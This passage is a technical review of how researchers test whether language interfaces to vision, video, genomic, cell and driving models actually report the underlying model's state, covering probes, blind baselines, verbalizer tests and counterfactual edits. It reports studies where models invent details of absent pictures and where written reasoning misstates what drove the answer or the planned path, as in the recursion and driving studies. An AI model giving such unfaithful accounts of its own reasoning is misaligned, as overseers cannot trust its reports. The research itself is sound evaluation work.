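The comparison relies on the probe, which was trained on labels and may have learned to compute the property itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied language models, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

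A related check is to shuffle the correct answers among the items and retrain the probe. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this 1,000 times for each probe on 14 frozen encoders, and marked a score as meaningful only if it beat 95 percent of the shuffled runs. This guards against scores that are due to luck, but it can't detect a probe that computes the property from simpler features. Shuffling leaves no rule to learn, so even a very powerful probe would fail on new items.

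Running the same probe on other features is more informative. The probe that read speed from V-JEPA scored 36.4 percent on SigLIP's features, so it couldn't compute relative speed from any description of the frames. But on the easier task of telling a clip from its half-speed copy, where guessing gives 50 percent, the probe scored 73.5 percent on SigLIP's features and 81.2 or 84.7 percent on V-JEPA's, depending on encoder size. Most of what it read from V-JEPA in that task was also available from SigLIP.

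Kim and colleagues don't report the most useful comparison, which would be the same probe on an untrained copy of V-JEPA. For chest X-rays, a probe can predict race fairly well even from a network with random weights. Speed could be similar, because a very crude measurement reveals it. In every training example the researchers sampled, the average difference between neighbouring frames was larger in the faster copy. An untrained network might preserve enough of that difference for a probe to use. The 86.7 percent therefore shows that a probe can read speed from V-JEPA's features and that the language model wasn't using it, but not that V-JEPA learned about speed from its training.

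*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) includes a clear example of a readout that only measures the input. Two pictures contain the same four squiggles in different places. One squiggle in the first picture is marked, and the model has to find its copy in the second. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41 percent of the time, while a readout that was given the squiggles' locations and compared the features there was right 100 percent of the time. But the copies are identical pixel for pixel, so their features would match in almost any encoder, and the language model had to find the locations itself. The direct readouts for matching points in *Hidden in plain sight* were also given locations, so part of the gap reported there may come from this difference in the comparison rather than from the language model.

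For a fairer comparison, Zhang trained a probe at the answer position, where the probe receives only the information the model has when it answers. This probe was right 64 percent of the time, which reduced the gap from 59 points to 23. After Zhang also corrected the model's answers for any general preference among the letters A to D, the gap was 21 points.

On photographs of different objects of the same kind, such as two cars, the same method located the loss earlier, before the answer reached the answer position. The probe at that position did no better than the model's answers, which were right about 44 percent of the time, but a readout from the vectors for the picture was 16 points better than the probe. Training only 32 of the language model's *attention heads*, the components that let one part of the input draw on another, raised accuracy from 43 to 71 percent. For the squiggles,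 a repair would have to act later, on how the model turns the result into a reply.

### Readable and used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the answer the probe read for the squiggles affected the model's reply, Zhang removed the directions the probe relied on or made them two or four times as strong. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The edits had just as little effect on photographs of the same scene, where the model usually answered correctly. The model must have reached those correct answers without relying on these directions, even though the probe could read the answers from them.

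Zhou and colleagues instead swapped internal states between an ordinary picture and its edited version. At the last position of the prompt, they replaced the state for the two-legged ostrich with the state for the three-legged one and measured how far the model's preference moved towards "3". Swapping at the middle layers did almost nothing, even though a probe could often read the correct count there. The effect became large only in roughly the last quarter of the layers. The swap changed just one position, so later layers could still draw on the original picture, which may partly explain the small effect in the middle layers. But the small effect also means that the count a probe could read at that position didn't determine the answer.

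The mismatch can also go the other way. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) swapped all the picture's vectors. This changed the answers fairly reliably in early and middle layers but less consistently at the last layer they tested, even though some of the properties were still readable in the late layers. Perhaps the model had already extracted the relevant information from those vectors. As a control, they also trained probes on the question without the picture. These probes did better than chance on one of the tasks because the list of options gave some of the answer away.

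All these experiments test what the language model uses. Removing the speed directions in V-JEPA-LM likewise changes only what the language model receives, after the encoder has finished, so it doesn't show whether V-JEPA uses speed to predict the hidden parts of a video. To test that, someone would have to remove those directions from the embeddings that V-JEPA's second network receives and check whether its predictions of moving objects get worse.

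## Finding statements that come from the interface instead of the predictor

A probe can reveal what an interface leaves out, but not what it adds, such as a sandcastle in every description of a beach. To find these additions, researchers remove or change the input and check whether the answers change.

### Answers about absent pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, put 200 questions about pictures to leading models of late 2025 without supplying any pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind evaluations commonly use, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates, and answers to medical questions were biased towards disease.

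These answers are hard to notice because many are correct. Without pictures, four models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

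Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training allows this. Let q be the question, v the picture and a the answer. The best model that ignores the picture has a higher loss than the best model overall, and the difference is exactly

I(a; v | q) = H(a | q) − H(a | q, v)

or how much the picture reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If 95 percent of bananas in the data are yellow and 5 percent are green, a model that never looks at the picture can answer "What colour is the banana?" with an average loss of 0.20, against 0 for a model that looks. With four equally common colours the difference would be 1.39. Training therefore does little to discourage guessing when the answers are predictable. It also rarely includes questions with a missing or wrong picture, so models don't learn to decline them.

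Ahmed and colleagues added such examples. They paired each training question with its own picture, a blank one, an unrelated one, and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, and trained the model to decline to answer for the last three. Across 15 training runs with 10 base models, the models invented answers for 45 to 88 percent of invalid pictures before this training and 3 to 18 percent after it. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong pictures of the same kind. The training also made models refuse to answer for some valid pictures, 3.5 to 25 percent of them in four runs of one model.

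*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) filters the answers instead, using CLIP to check whether the picture suits the question. This lowered the rate of invented answers from 57–75 percent, depending on the model, to 7.5 percent. But even when the picture suits the question, the answer may not have come from the picture.

### What counts as blind

To measure a blind baseline with an adapter, researchers can leave out the predictor's vectors, replace them with zeros, or use the vectors from a blank clip or a different clip. Zeros may disrupt a language model that has never received them, which would make the baseline too low. A different clip of the same kind is a harder test because the input looks normal and only its content is wrong.

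The prompt should stay the same too. Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from questions and compared GPT-5.1's answers when the prompt didn't mention the removal with its answers when the prompt said the picture was missing and asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, the model did better with the unchanged prompt in 23 subjects and worse in 5. A baseline that asks for guesses can therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the wording alone. Their text-only X-ray model suggests a stricter baseline, training a second interface on the same questions with no predictor.

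Discarding every question that some model answers correctly without the picture also removes questions answered by a lucky guess, and it probably leaves many whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues filtered three benchmarks this way and lost about three quarters of the questions. On the questions left in a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. They recommend using the filtered tests only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

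A blind baseline is an average, so it can't show whether a particular answer came from the input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture, but treats the result only as a proxy. A model asked about the color of a banana might guess "yellow" without the picture, then give the same answer with the picture because it detected the color. A more informative test is to change the picture so that the familiar answer is wrong.

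### Familiar answers to altered pictures

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 27 classic visual illusions and on altered versions in which the familiar answer was wrong. In one illusion, two circles of equal size look different because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. In an altered version, the two circles really do differ in size. GPT-5 got 91.7 percent of the original pictures right and 4.5 percent of the altered ones. A picture counted as right only if GPT-5 correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"

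Sun and colleagues repeated the test without the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.6 to 52.2 percent. So GPT-5 had some trouble with the plain comparison too, but its accuracy fell about twice as much when the picture resembled a famous illusion. The Qwen models' accuracy fell less with the illusion than without it, which the researchers attribute to weak visual processing. A repeated answer can therefore have causes other than the language model's expectations.

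Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures with one unexpected object, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted a picture only if the model gave the expected answer without seeing the picture. Eleven open models answered according to the picture in 64 to 82 percent of cases. When the researchers gave three of the models a blank grey image instead, nearly all of these answers disappeared, so the answers had depended on the picture.

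Vankadaru and DuTell also found that turning only the unexpected object grey weakened the preference for the correct answer in most models, while turning an equally large area elsewhere grey had almost no effect. Three leading models from autumn 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) gave the answer that matched the picture 83 to 91 percent of the time when they received only the part with the object, and 30 to 51 percent when they received only a random part of the same size. So models that invent descriptions of absent pictures may still rely on a picture when they have one.

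Altering a picture changes both the predictor's latent state and what a person would say about the picture. An interface whose statements change accordingly is using its input, but it could still be a human simulator. Research on interfaces for language models has gone further in distinguishing human simulators from interfaces that report the model's latent state.

### Answering without the model's internals

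*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* studies interfaces in which one language model, the *verbalizer*, describes another, the *target*. The target processes a text, and the verbalizer receives the target's activations (latent state) and answers questions about them. Patchscopes inserts the activations into a verbalizer that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers.

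The simplest test gives the verbalizer the original text instead of the activations. If the text mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency, a language model can answer "dollar" without any information from the target. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact, with the same base model as target and verbalizer.

| | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
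| Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage, so questions like these can't show whether the verbalizers used what the target had learned.

A second test checks whether the activations contain enough of the text for the verbalizer to answer from it. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations at one layer of Llama, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.61 for LIT on the same layer. LIT was better on some kinds, such as athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58), but its overall score could have come from recovering the text.

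For a video predictor, the interface's language model usually can't take the first test itself because it can't take in raw video. A person or a separate captioning model can watch the clip and answer the same questions instead. If they score as high as the interface, the questions don't require anything from the predictor beyond what is visible in the clip. A lower score is less conclusive than with language models, where the target and verbalizer began with the same weights, because a captioning model may just be worse at recognising things.

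The reconstruction test would train a decoder to turn the latent state back into video and have the describer answer from the reconstruction. A good score would mean a human simulator could get everything it needs from the latent state. But V-JEPA's training discourages it from keeping unpredictable detail, so the reconstruction might be vague. A decoder that produces sharp pictures anyway has to fill in the missing detail from its own training. For example, it would probably make a flamingo pink even if the predictor did not represent colour.

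### Facts that only one model has learned

The third test gives the two models different knowledge. The researchers invented people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite food, and trained only the target on their biographies. They then had the target read texts that named a person without stating the attribute, and asked the verbalizer for that attribute. In one version the attributes suited the names, in another the researchers shuffled them, and in a third both the people and the attributes were made up, including the words for them.

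With suitable attributes, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of the time after the facts were shuffled. The country could apparently be guessed from the name. Even when the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better, which is strong evidence that it was answering from its own associations instead of from what the target had learned.

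In the made-up world, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes. This result is hard to interpret because a verbalizer will struggle to write a word that wasn't in its training data, even if it reads the activations correctly. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are ordinary words.

The researchers also taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The target's activations then couldn't contain the facts, but the verbalizer still answered correctly 12 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the attribute and the method. Some of these answers were right by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was scored as correct if any one of its many outputs was right. It is more telling that accuracy was about the same with a target that had learned the facts. LIT averaged 24 percent with that target and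 27 percent with the one that hadn't learned them, and Patchscopes averaged 35 and 37 percent.

Other interfaces do better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks and tested them on a rebuilt version of the shuffled facts. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without this training to 14 percent with all of it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 percent. So the verbalizers recovered some knowledge that was not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their verbalizers often guess wrong and never learned to express uncertainty.

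The clearest positive result comes from keeping the text the same and changing the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of each of four language models. Each version had learned to hint at one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of the words, and a verbalizer trained on the unmodified model described their activations. The verbalizer named the version's own word at 12 to 25 percent of text positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the targets.

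A similar test should work for a video predictor. Researchers could train two copies a little further, one on videos where a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out on the far side, and the other on videos where it always rolls back. If a clip ends while the ball is out of sight, the two copies will predict different things from the same clip. An interface trained on the original predictor should answer "Where will the ball appear?" differently for the two copies, while a human simulator would give the same answer for both.

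The extra training has to be light, or the interface may lose its ability to read the latent state. Reading a different model's activations is hard even with training. Ministral, trained with LIT to verbalize Llama's activations, scored 0 to 20 percent on facts where Llama itself had scored 41 to 84 percent. The test also has to use regularities that ordinary words can describe. A video predictor learns how things move and look, but not names or biographies, so a wrong answer about something unfamiliar may only mean that the interface lacked a word for it.

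The reverse test is easier to carry over. Researchers could use text alone to teach the language model that a certain striped toy is hollow, then show the predictor videos of the toy that don't reveal whether it is hollow. If the interface's answer describes the toy as hollow, that part comes from the language model.

### Swapping latent states

A more direct intervention keeps the question and replaces one clip's latent state with another's. If the two clips have different correct answers but the interface's answer doesn't change, the answer probably didn't depend on the latent state. The clips should differ only in the property in question, or the answer may change for some other reason. Like altering the picture, swapping the latent state can't rule out a human simulator.

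Researchers can also replace the predictor with an untrained one and train a new interface on its features, as in the LiMBeR experiments. This measures how much an interface can do when the predictor has learned nothing. Reusing the existing interface would reveal little, because it has never received such features and will probably fail.

Swapping the descriptions instead helps when an interface writes freely. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied verbalizers trained to write descriptions from which another network can reconstruct the activations. They had a separate language model answer questions from these descriptions alone, and computed

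log [ p(correct answer | matching description) / p(correct answer | description of a similar text) ]

The similar text has a different answer, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description scores 0 if it includes only that somebody lent a book. If the right description raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. For video, the two descriptions could come from a clip and its slowed-down copy.

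In all four publicly released systems, more than 75 percent of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the original text or had no support in it. Yet a reader with only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. One text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about a real name, but it gave three wrong names. Some unsupported claims may still reflect the activations, for instance if the target predicted a name that the text never mentions. It is safest to trust a description's general subject more than its details.

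### Editing one property

Swapping a whole latent state changes many things at once. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, replaced a single concept in the vectors that Qwen3-VL uses for a picture. They first found a direction v for each word, using the attention heads with which the model reads printed text. To turn an ant into an iPod, they changed each vector a to

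a − λ v(ant) + αλ v(iPod), where λ = a · v(ant) / ‖v(ant)‖²

Here λ measures how much "ant" the vector contains, so the edit has little effect on the rest of the picture, and α sets the strength of the new concept. The model then described a glossy, reddish-brown iPod resting on a green plant stem. When the edit replaced a tractor with a revolver, the wheels, licence plate and driver were still there, so the model described a revolver that someone had modified to resemble a car. The description followed the edit, but the language model made up the modification to reconcile the parts.

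de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, found directions for editing by measuring how small changes in the picture's vectors affect the language model's answer. If J is the matrix of these effects and w(yes) and w(no) are the output weights for the two answers, the direction for changing "no" to "yes" is

δ = Jᵀ ( w(yes) − w(no) )

Edits along such directions reversed the model's answer about an attribute 89.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.6 percent for directions from a linear probe trained on the same number of pictures. When both methods were adjusted to succeed 40 percent of the time, the new edits unintentionally changed the name the model gave the object in 4.7 percent of cases, compared with 16.8 percent for the probe's edits. The probe identified objects more accurately (86.8 percent correct, against 78.7 percent for the new directions), but edits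 along its directions produced the intended name only 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for the new edits. The best direction for reading a property can therefore be a poor guide to what the interface uses.

But δ comes from the interface, so a successful edit doesn't show that the predictor represents the property. To test that, researchers should take the direction from the predictor, for example by averaging the difference between its states for pairs of clips that differ only in where a hidden ball is. They could then edit V-JEPA's embeddings along that direction and check whether its prediction of the ball's reappearance changes along with the interface's answer. If both change, the answer depends on information that the predictor also uses. Concept bottlenecks allow similar edits, but the edited score feeds a new classifier instead of the original predictor.

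An interface's own account of what it relied on can be wrong, so asking for one doesn't replace these experiments. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) added pictures of simple coloured shapes to a programming task that models could solve with or without recursion (a function that calls itself). A red heart made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 switch from never using recursion to always using it. When a shape affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice, 71.5 percent of its written reasoning described the shape as irrelevant, and when a shape had no effect, 19.3 percent described it as influencing the choice.

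### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a language model attached to a frozen video predictor answers questions about 1,000 clips in which a ball rolls behind a screen. Each question asks where the ball is now and offers four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The numbers in this example are invented.

A blind baseline, which is a second interface trained on the same questions without the predictor, is right 45 percent of the time. The 20 points above chance come from the wording of the questions and from some answers being more common than others.

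The real interface scores 70 percent and the blind interface 45 percent, so some of the real interface's answers depend on the latent state, but we can't tell from the score which ones. Suppose it reads a share r of the answers correctly from the latent state and guesses the rest as well as the blind interface does. Then r + 0.45(1 − r) = 0.70, and r is about 0.45. Another 25 percent of its answers would be lucky guesses, or more than a third of its correct answers.

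A linear probe reads the ball's position correctly from the latent state 90 percent of the time, much more often than the interface reports it. The interface therefore omits some information that the latent state contains, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the interface's correct answers come from the information the probe found.

For language models, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests collecting inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers, then checking whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. Here the auditors collect a disagreement set of 100 extra clips on which the predictor and a human describer disagree. To identify the predictor's conclusion for each clip, they find which of four possible continuations has embeddings closest to the ones it predicted. The probe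 can't supply this label because it was trained on the ball's true position, so it may recover that position from a latent state that still leads to a wrong prediction.

In 60 of the clips the predictor is right, perhaps because a faint shadow shows that the ball has turned back and people overlook it. In the other 40 people are right, perhaps because they recognise a magnet and the predictor has never encountered one. Now imagine three interfaces, all of which score 70 percent on the ordinary clips:

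| | Gives the predictor's answer when it is right (60 clips) | Gives the predictor's answer when it is wrong (40 clips) | Gives the describer's answer (100 clips) | Correct (100 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 6 | 4 | 70 | 34 |
| Interface B | 42 | 28 | 10 | 46 |
| Interface C | 42 | 4 | 34 | 70 |

In the remaining 20 clips, each interface gives some other answer. Interface A behaves like a human simulator and B like a direct translator. C agrees with whichever of A and B is right, so it behaves like an interface trained to estimate the truth. To learn what the predictor has inferred, the auditors should choose B, although it is wrong about more than half of these clips.

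The auditors should also run the blind interface on the 100 clips. If it gives the describer's answer on 65 of them, most of A's agreement with people may come from the wording of the questions instead of the clips' appearance. If it does so on only 25, much of that agreement must come from the latent state.

The blind baseline, the interface's score and the probe's score are the same for A, B and C, so they don't distinguish the three. A larger ordinary test wouldn't help much. If 10 of the 1,000 clips were like those in the disagreement set, the overall scores of A, B and C would differ by less than half a percentage point.

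## Interfaces for genomes, cells and driving

In the audit with the rolling ball, a person could watch each clip and say where the ball seemed to be, but nobody can tell what 600 letters of DNA do by looking at them. People who build interfaces for DNA or cells therefore take their descriptions from experiments, databases and published annotations. Some of these interfaces also receive written background along with the measurements. A human simulator here would give the answer that usually goes with that text, which is the easy way to get a good score.

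### Three interfaces for biological data

Richard, de Almeida and colleagues built *ChatNT* (2024) to answer English questions about DNA. It joins the Nucleotide Transformer, a model trained on raw genomes, to the language model Vicuna-7B. An adapter condenses the DNA model's output into 64 vectors, which replace the DNA sequence in the question. The adapter also receives the question, so it can select the relevant information.

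The researchers made the training data by rephrasing existing datasets for 27 tasks as questions and answers, which contain 3.6 billion letters of DNA. One task is to say whether a sequence contains a promoter (a place where a cell starts reading a gene), and another is to estimate a protein's melting point. On a separate benchmark of 18 tasks, ChatNT had an average Matthews correlation of 0.77, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Nucleotide Transformer alone, tuned separately for each task, had reached 0.69. But Richard and colleagues froze only the language model and let training change the DNA model, so ChatNT's answers are weak evidence of what the original Nucleotide Transformer had learned from genomes alone.

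BioReason connects a frozen DNA model, Evo 2, to a small language model, Qwen3, through a trainable layer. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), BioReason is trained first on worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. Its main task comes from KEGG, a database of the molecular pathways through which genes act. Each question gives a normal DNA sequence, a version with a mutation, and a text that names the mutated gene and describes its pathway. The model must name the resulting disease. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. After training on worked examples, one reached about 90 percent accuracy on pathways from the training data. On new pathways, its accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then declined with further training.

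CellWhisperer works with gene expression profiles, which are lists of numbers recording how active each of roughly 20,000 genes is in a sample. In *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*, Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues (2025) collected 1.08 million profiles from two public databases. A language model condensed the notes stored with each sample into a short description, with details such as the tissue, the disease and its stage. Contrastive training then matched the embeddings of profiles and descriptions. Matching profiles to names gave an AUC of 0.94 for 20 common cell types and 0.82 for 229 disease subtypes. A chat version passes the profile's embedding through an adapter to the language model Mistral 7B.

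### Shuffling the measurements

These scores don't show whether the answers depend on the biological data. In their main results, Richard and colleagues compare ChatNT with other models, not with ChatNT run with its DNA input missing or scrambled. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of all three systems. The researchers shuffled the letters of each sequence, or the activity values among a cell's genes, and left the accompanying text unchanged. They also paired the features of one sequence or cell with the text of another and checked which one the answer matched. For BioReason, they used one of Fesser and colleagues' versions because the original developers had not released theirs.

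| | Score with intact data | Score with shuffled data | When features and text disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatNT, splice donor sites | 98.8% | 50.2% | Not tested |
| BioReason, disease | 84.7% | 84.7% | Follows the text in 97.9% of cases |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | 0.855 | 0.856 | Follows the text in 99.7% of cases |
| CellWhisperer, lung cells | 0.84 | 0.25 | Follows the features in 96.1% of cases |

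The last two rows use different scales. BioReason-Pro's score measures how well the predicted functions match the known ones. CellWhisperer's score is higher when the language model assigns the correct cell type a higher probability relative to other answers.

ChatNT clearly uses the DNA. A splice donor site marks one end of a stretch that the cell cuts out of a gene's transcript. Questions about these sites contain no information about the particular sequence, and half the correct answers are "yes", so ChatNT could only guess without the DNA. CellWhisperer also depends on its measurements, although its last figure makes it look slightly better than it is, because the test included only cells that the model had already identified correctly from the features alone.

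BioReason's accuracy didn't change when nonsense replaced its DNA input, although 7 percent of its answers did. This is mostly because 1,284 of the dataset's 1,449 questions have text that always goes with the same disease, so training on them doesn't push the model to use the DNA. A table listing the usual disease for each text would answer at least those 1,284 questions correctly, or 89 percent, which is more than BioReason answered correctly.

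On the other 165 questions, a linear probe on Evo 2's features was right 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent for a predictor that used only the text. The difference is about five questions, and it came from questions about a single gene. So the features contain some information about the disease, but there is little evidence that BioReason leaves much useful information unused.

The case is stronger for BioReason-Pro, a related model for proteins. It receives features from a protein model, ESM3, together with text that includes another model's predictions of the protein's function. Fang and colleagues chose 540 proteins from families whose members differ in function, so that the family name wouldn't reveal the answer. A probe on ESM3's features predicted whether a protein binds DNA with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for BioReason-Pro, so the interface does seem to leave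 out something that the predictor represents. But accompanying text doesn't always override the sequence. When the protein name conflicted with the sequence, Prot2Text-V2, which also describes proteins, followed the sequence in 97 percent of cases.

A falling score shows that the answers depend on the sequence, but a language model might do as well by reading the letters itself. This seems possible for splice sites, since InstaDeep's *Talking biology with ChatNT* (2025) traced ChatNT's answers back to the input and found that the letter pairs GT and AG, well-known markers of these sites, mattered most. But general language models do badly without special training. *Biology-Instructions* (2024) found that GPT-4 struggled with biological sequences.

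*Mind the Gap No More* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. They used no DNA model and added each six-letter piece of DNA to a small language model's vocabulary as a new word. This scored 0.62 on the benchmark of 18 tasks, compared with 0.55 for a version of ChatNT rebuilt around the same language model. With one new word per letter, which is closer to plain text, the score was 0.54. But Li and colleagues trained all the language model's weights in their own design, while ChatNT's design keeps them frozen. The original ChatNT, with its larger language model, scored 0.77. Li and colleagues' design also scored 99.3 percent on the KEGG questions, but this is weak evidence that it can read DNA, because the text usually reveals the disease.

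Cell2Sentence-Scale takes a cell's raw data as text, with gene names listed from most to least active. Fang and colleagues tested it on the same cells as CellWhisperer but scored the two differently, so the results don't show which approach works better. There seems to be no published comparison for ChatNT, BioReason or CellWhisperer that changes only whether the language model receives features or raw text.

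### Explanations that don't follow the data

BioReason also writes out its reasoning, beginning with the letters that the mutation changed. Comparing the two sequences shows whether those letters are right, without human judgement. For all 145 held-out questions, the version trained by reinforcement learning wrote that a T had become a C, even when the DNA was shuffled. This was correct for 7.2 percent of the mutations that replace one letter with another. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reader would notice the mistake only by comparing many of them or checking the sequence.

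Fang and colleagues tried to fix this by training the model to name the changed letters in a short answer. Its accuracy rose to 67.1 percent, but was only 12.2 percent when the DNA was shuffled, so this answer did depend on the sequence. However, nearly all the test questions used DNA that was also in the training data. On new DNA, the model was right 14.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for always giving the most common change. Similar training had taught V-JEPA-LM to recognise speed in new videos, but BioReason apparently memorised its examples, perhaps because the dataset has only 708 pairs of sequences. BioReason's answers about disease still hardly depended on the DNA.

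Cell2Sentence-Scale evidently relies on the genes that best distinguish each cell type, but it mostly lists other genes when asked which ones supported its answer. Deleting the distinguishing genes cut its accuracy from 44.6 to 12.7 percent, while deleting the same number of similarly active genes had no effect. The model listed more than 60 supporting genes per cell, and only about 11 percent of them were distinguishing ones. Most were genes for ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, which are active in nearly every cell. The first five genes on each list were a better guide than the rest.

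### Commentary for self-driving cars

Driving is different because anyone can watch the road and explain what a driver is doing. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) used explanations written by people who had watched videos of human driving to train a text generator that explains a driving network's actions. If the car speeds up at a junction, the generator might produce "because the light has turned green".

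A commentator like this can be plausible without any connection to the controller, because it learns what people would write about the scene and the manoeuvre, as with the justifications for photographs. Suppose a car approaches a red light behind another car that is braking. The controller may slow down only because of the car in front, while the commentary gives the light as the reason. On most roads the two causes occur together, so the commentary would nearly always sound right and match the car's behaviour.

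The attention maps in the 2018 paper were meant to prevent this. In one design, the commentator works from the regions that the controller attended to. In another, it has its own map, and training penalises differences between the two maps. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) explains that the model used for comparison had no such constraint. Sharing regions makes the commentary less likely to cite something the controller never attended to. But a region can contain both the light and the braking car, and the choice of words still comes from people.

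Wayve, a British self-driving company, collected commentary from its expert drivers while they drove, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*. These explanations are closer in time to the driving than those of someone watching a video later, but they still give a human driver's reasons. LINGO-1, released in 2023, only commented on driving. Its successor, LINGO-2, predicts a path and comments on it, as Automotive World reports. Producing both in one model makes it possible for the commentary to match the path but doesn't guarantee it. In *SimLingo* (2025), Renz, Chen and colleagues, some of them at Wayve, warn that a model's answers could be inconsistent with its behaviour unless training ties them to its actions.

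### Comparing the words with the path

Researchers have since measured this. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied models that write their reasoning before planning a path. They changed the written reasoning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", left the camera pictures alone, and let the model plan again. If a is the original path, a′ the path after the change, and a″ the path after a harmless rewording, the effect is

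D(a′, a) − D(a″, a)

where D is the average distance between two paths at matching moments. Subtracting the second term removes the part of the response that comes from any change of wording. To put the result in proportion, they compared it with how far the path moves when the cameras go blank. The table gives percentages of that distance, calculated from their results on one set of drives. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, that the model's own reasoning had named.

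| | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning's content changed | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 1–10% | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 2–15% | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 14–19% | 46% |

AutoVLA usually does what its reasoning states, but changing the content of that reasoning has little effect on its path. The most likely explanation is that the reasoning and the path both follow from the scene, and the path depends little on the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning has a larger effect, perhaps because the model rarely receives an empty text. Alpamayo-1.5's path does respond to changed reasoning, but its stated direction predicts the actual one no better than chance. This may be partly because its manoeuvres are often small, and a car that steers slightly left on a road bending right still ends up to the right. So a system's actions can match its words without depending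 on them, or depend on them without matching.

In some driving models, the planned path can't depend on the stated reasoning. Manalu and colleagues had to exclude OmniDrive because its planner doesn't receive the reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models contradictory reasoning for the same scene, including reasons for emergency braking and for hard acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. The paper concludes that current models produce their reasoning in parallel with the path.

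Driving better doesn't make a model follow its stated reasoning more closely either. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of all the models tested, but its steering and acceleration fully matched its stated reasoning in only 14 percent of scenarios, compared with 30 to 39 percent for general-purpose models with no special training in driving.

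Developers can train for agreement, and *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several systems that do. One reward, from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), is positive when

p(â | o, z) > p(â | o)

where o is what the model observes, z its reasoning and â the path it chose. The reasoning has to make the model more confident in its own path. This rewards a model for announcing what it will do, but not for giving the right cause. "Turning left because a pedestrian is crossing" can earn the reward through the words "turning left" alone, even if the pedestrian made no difference.

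### Outcomes that can check a report

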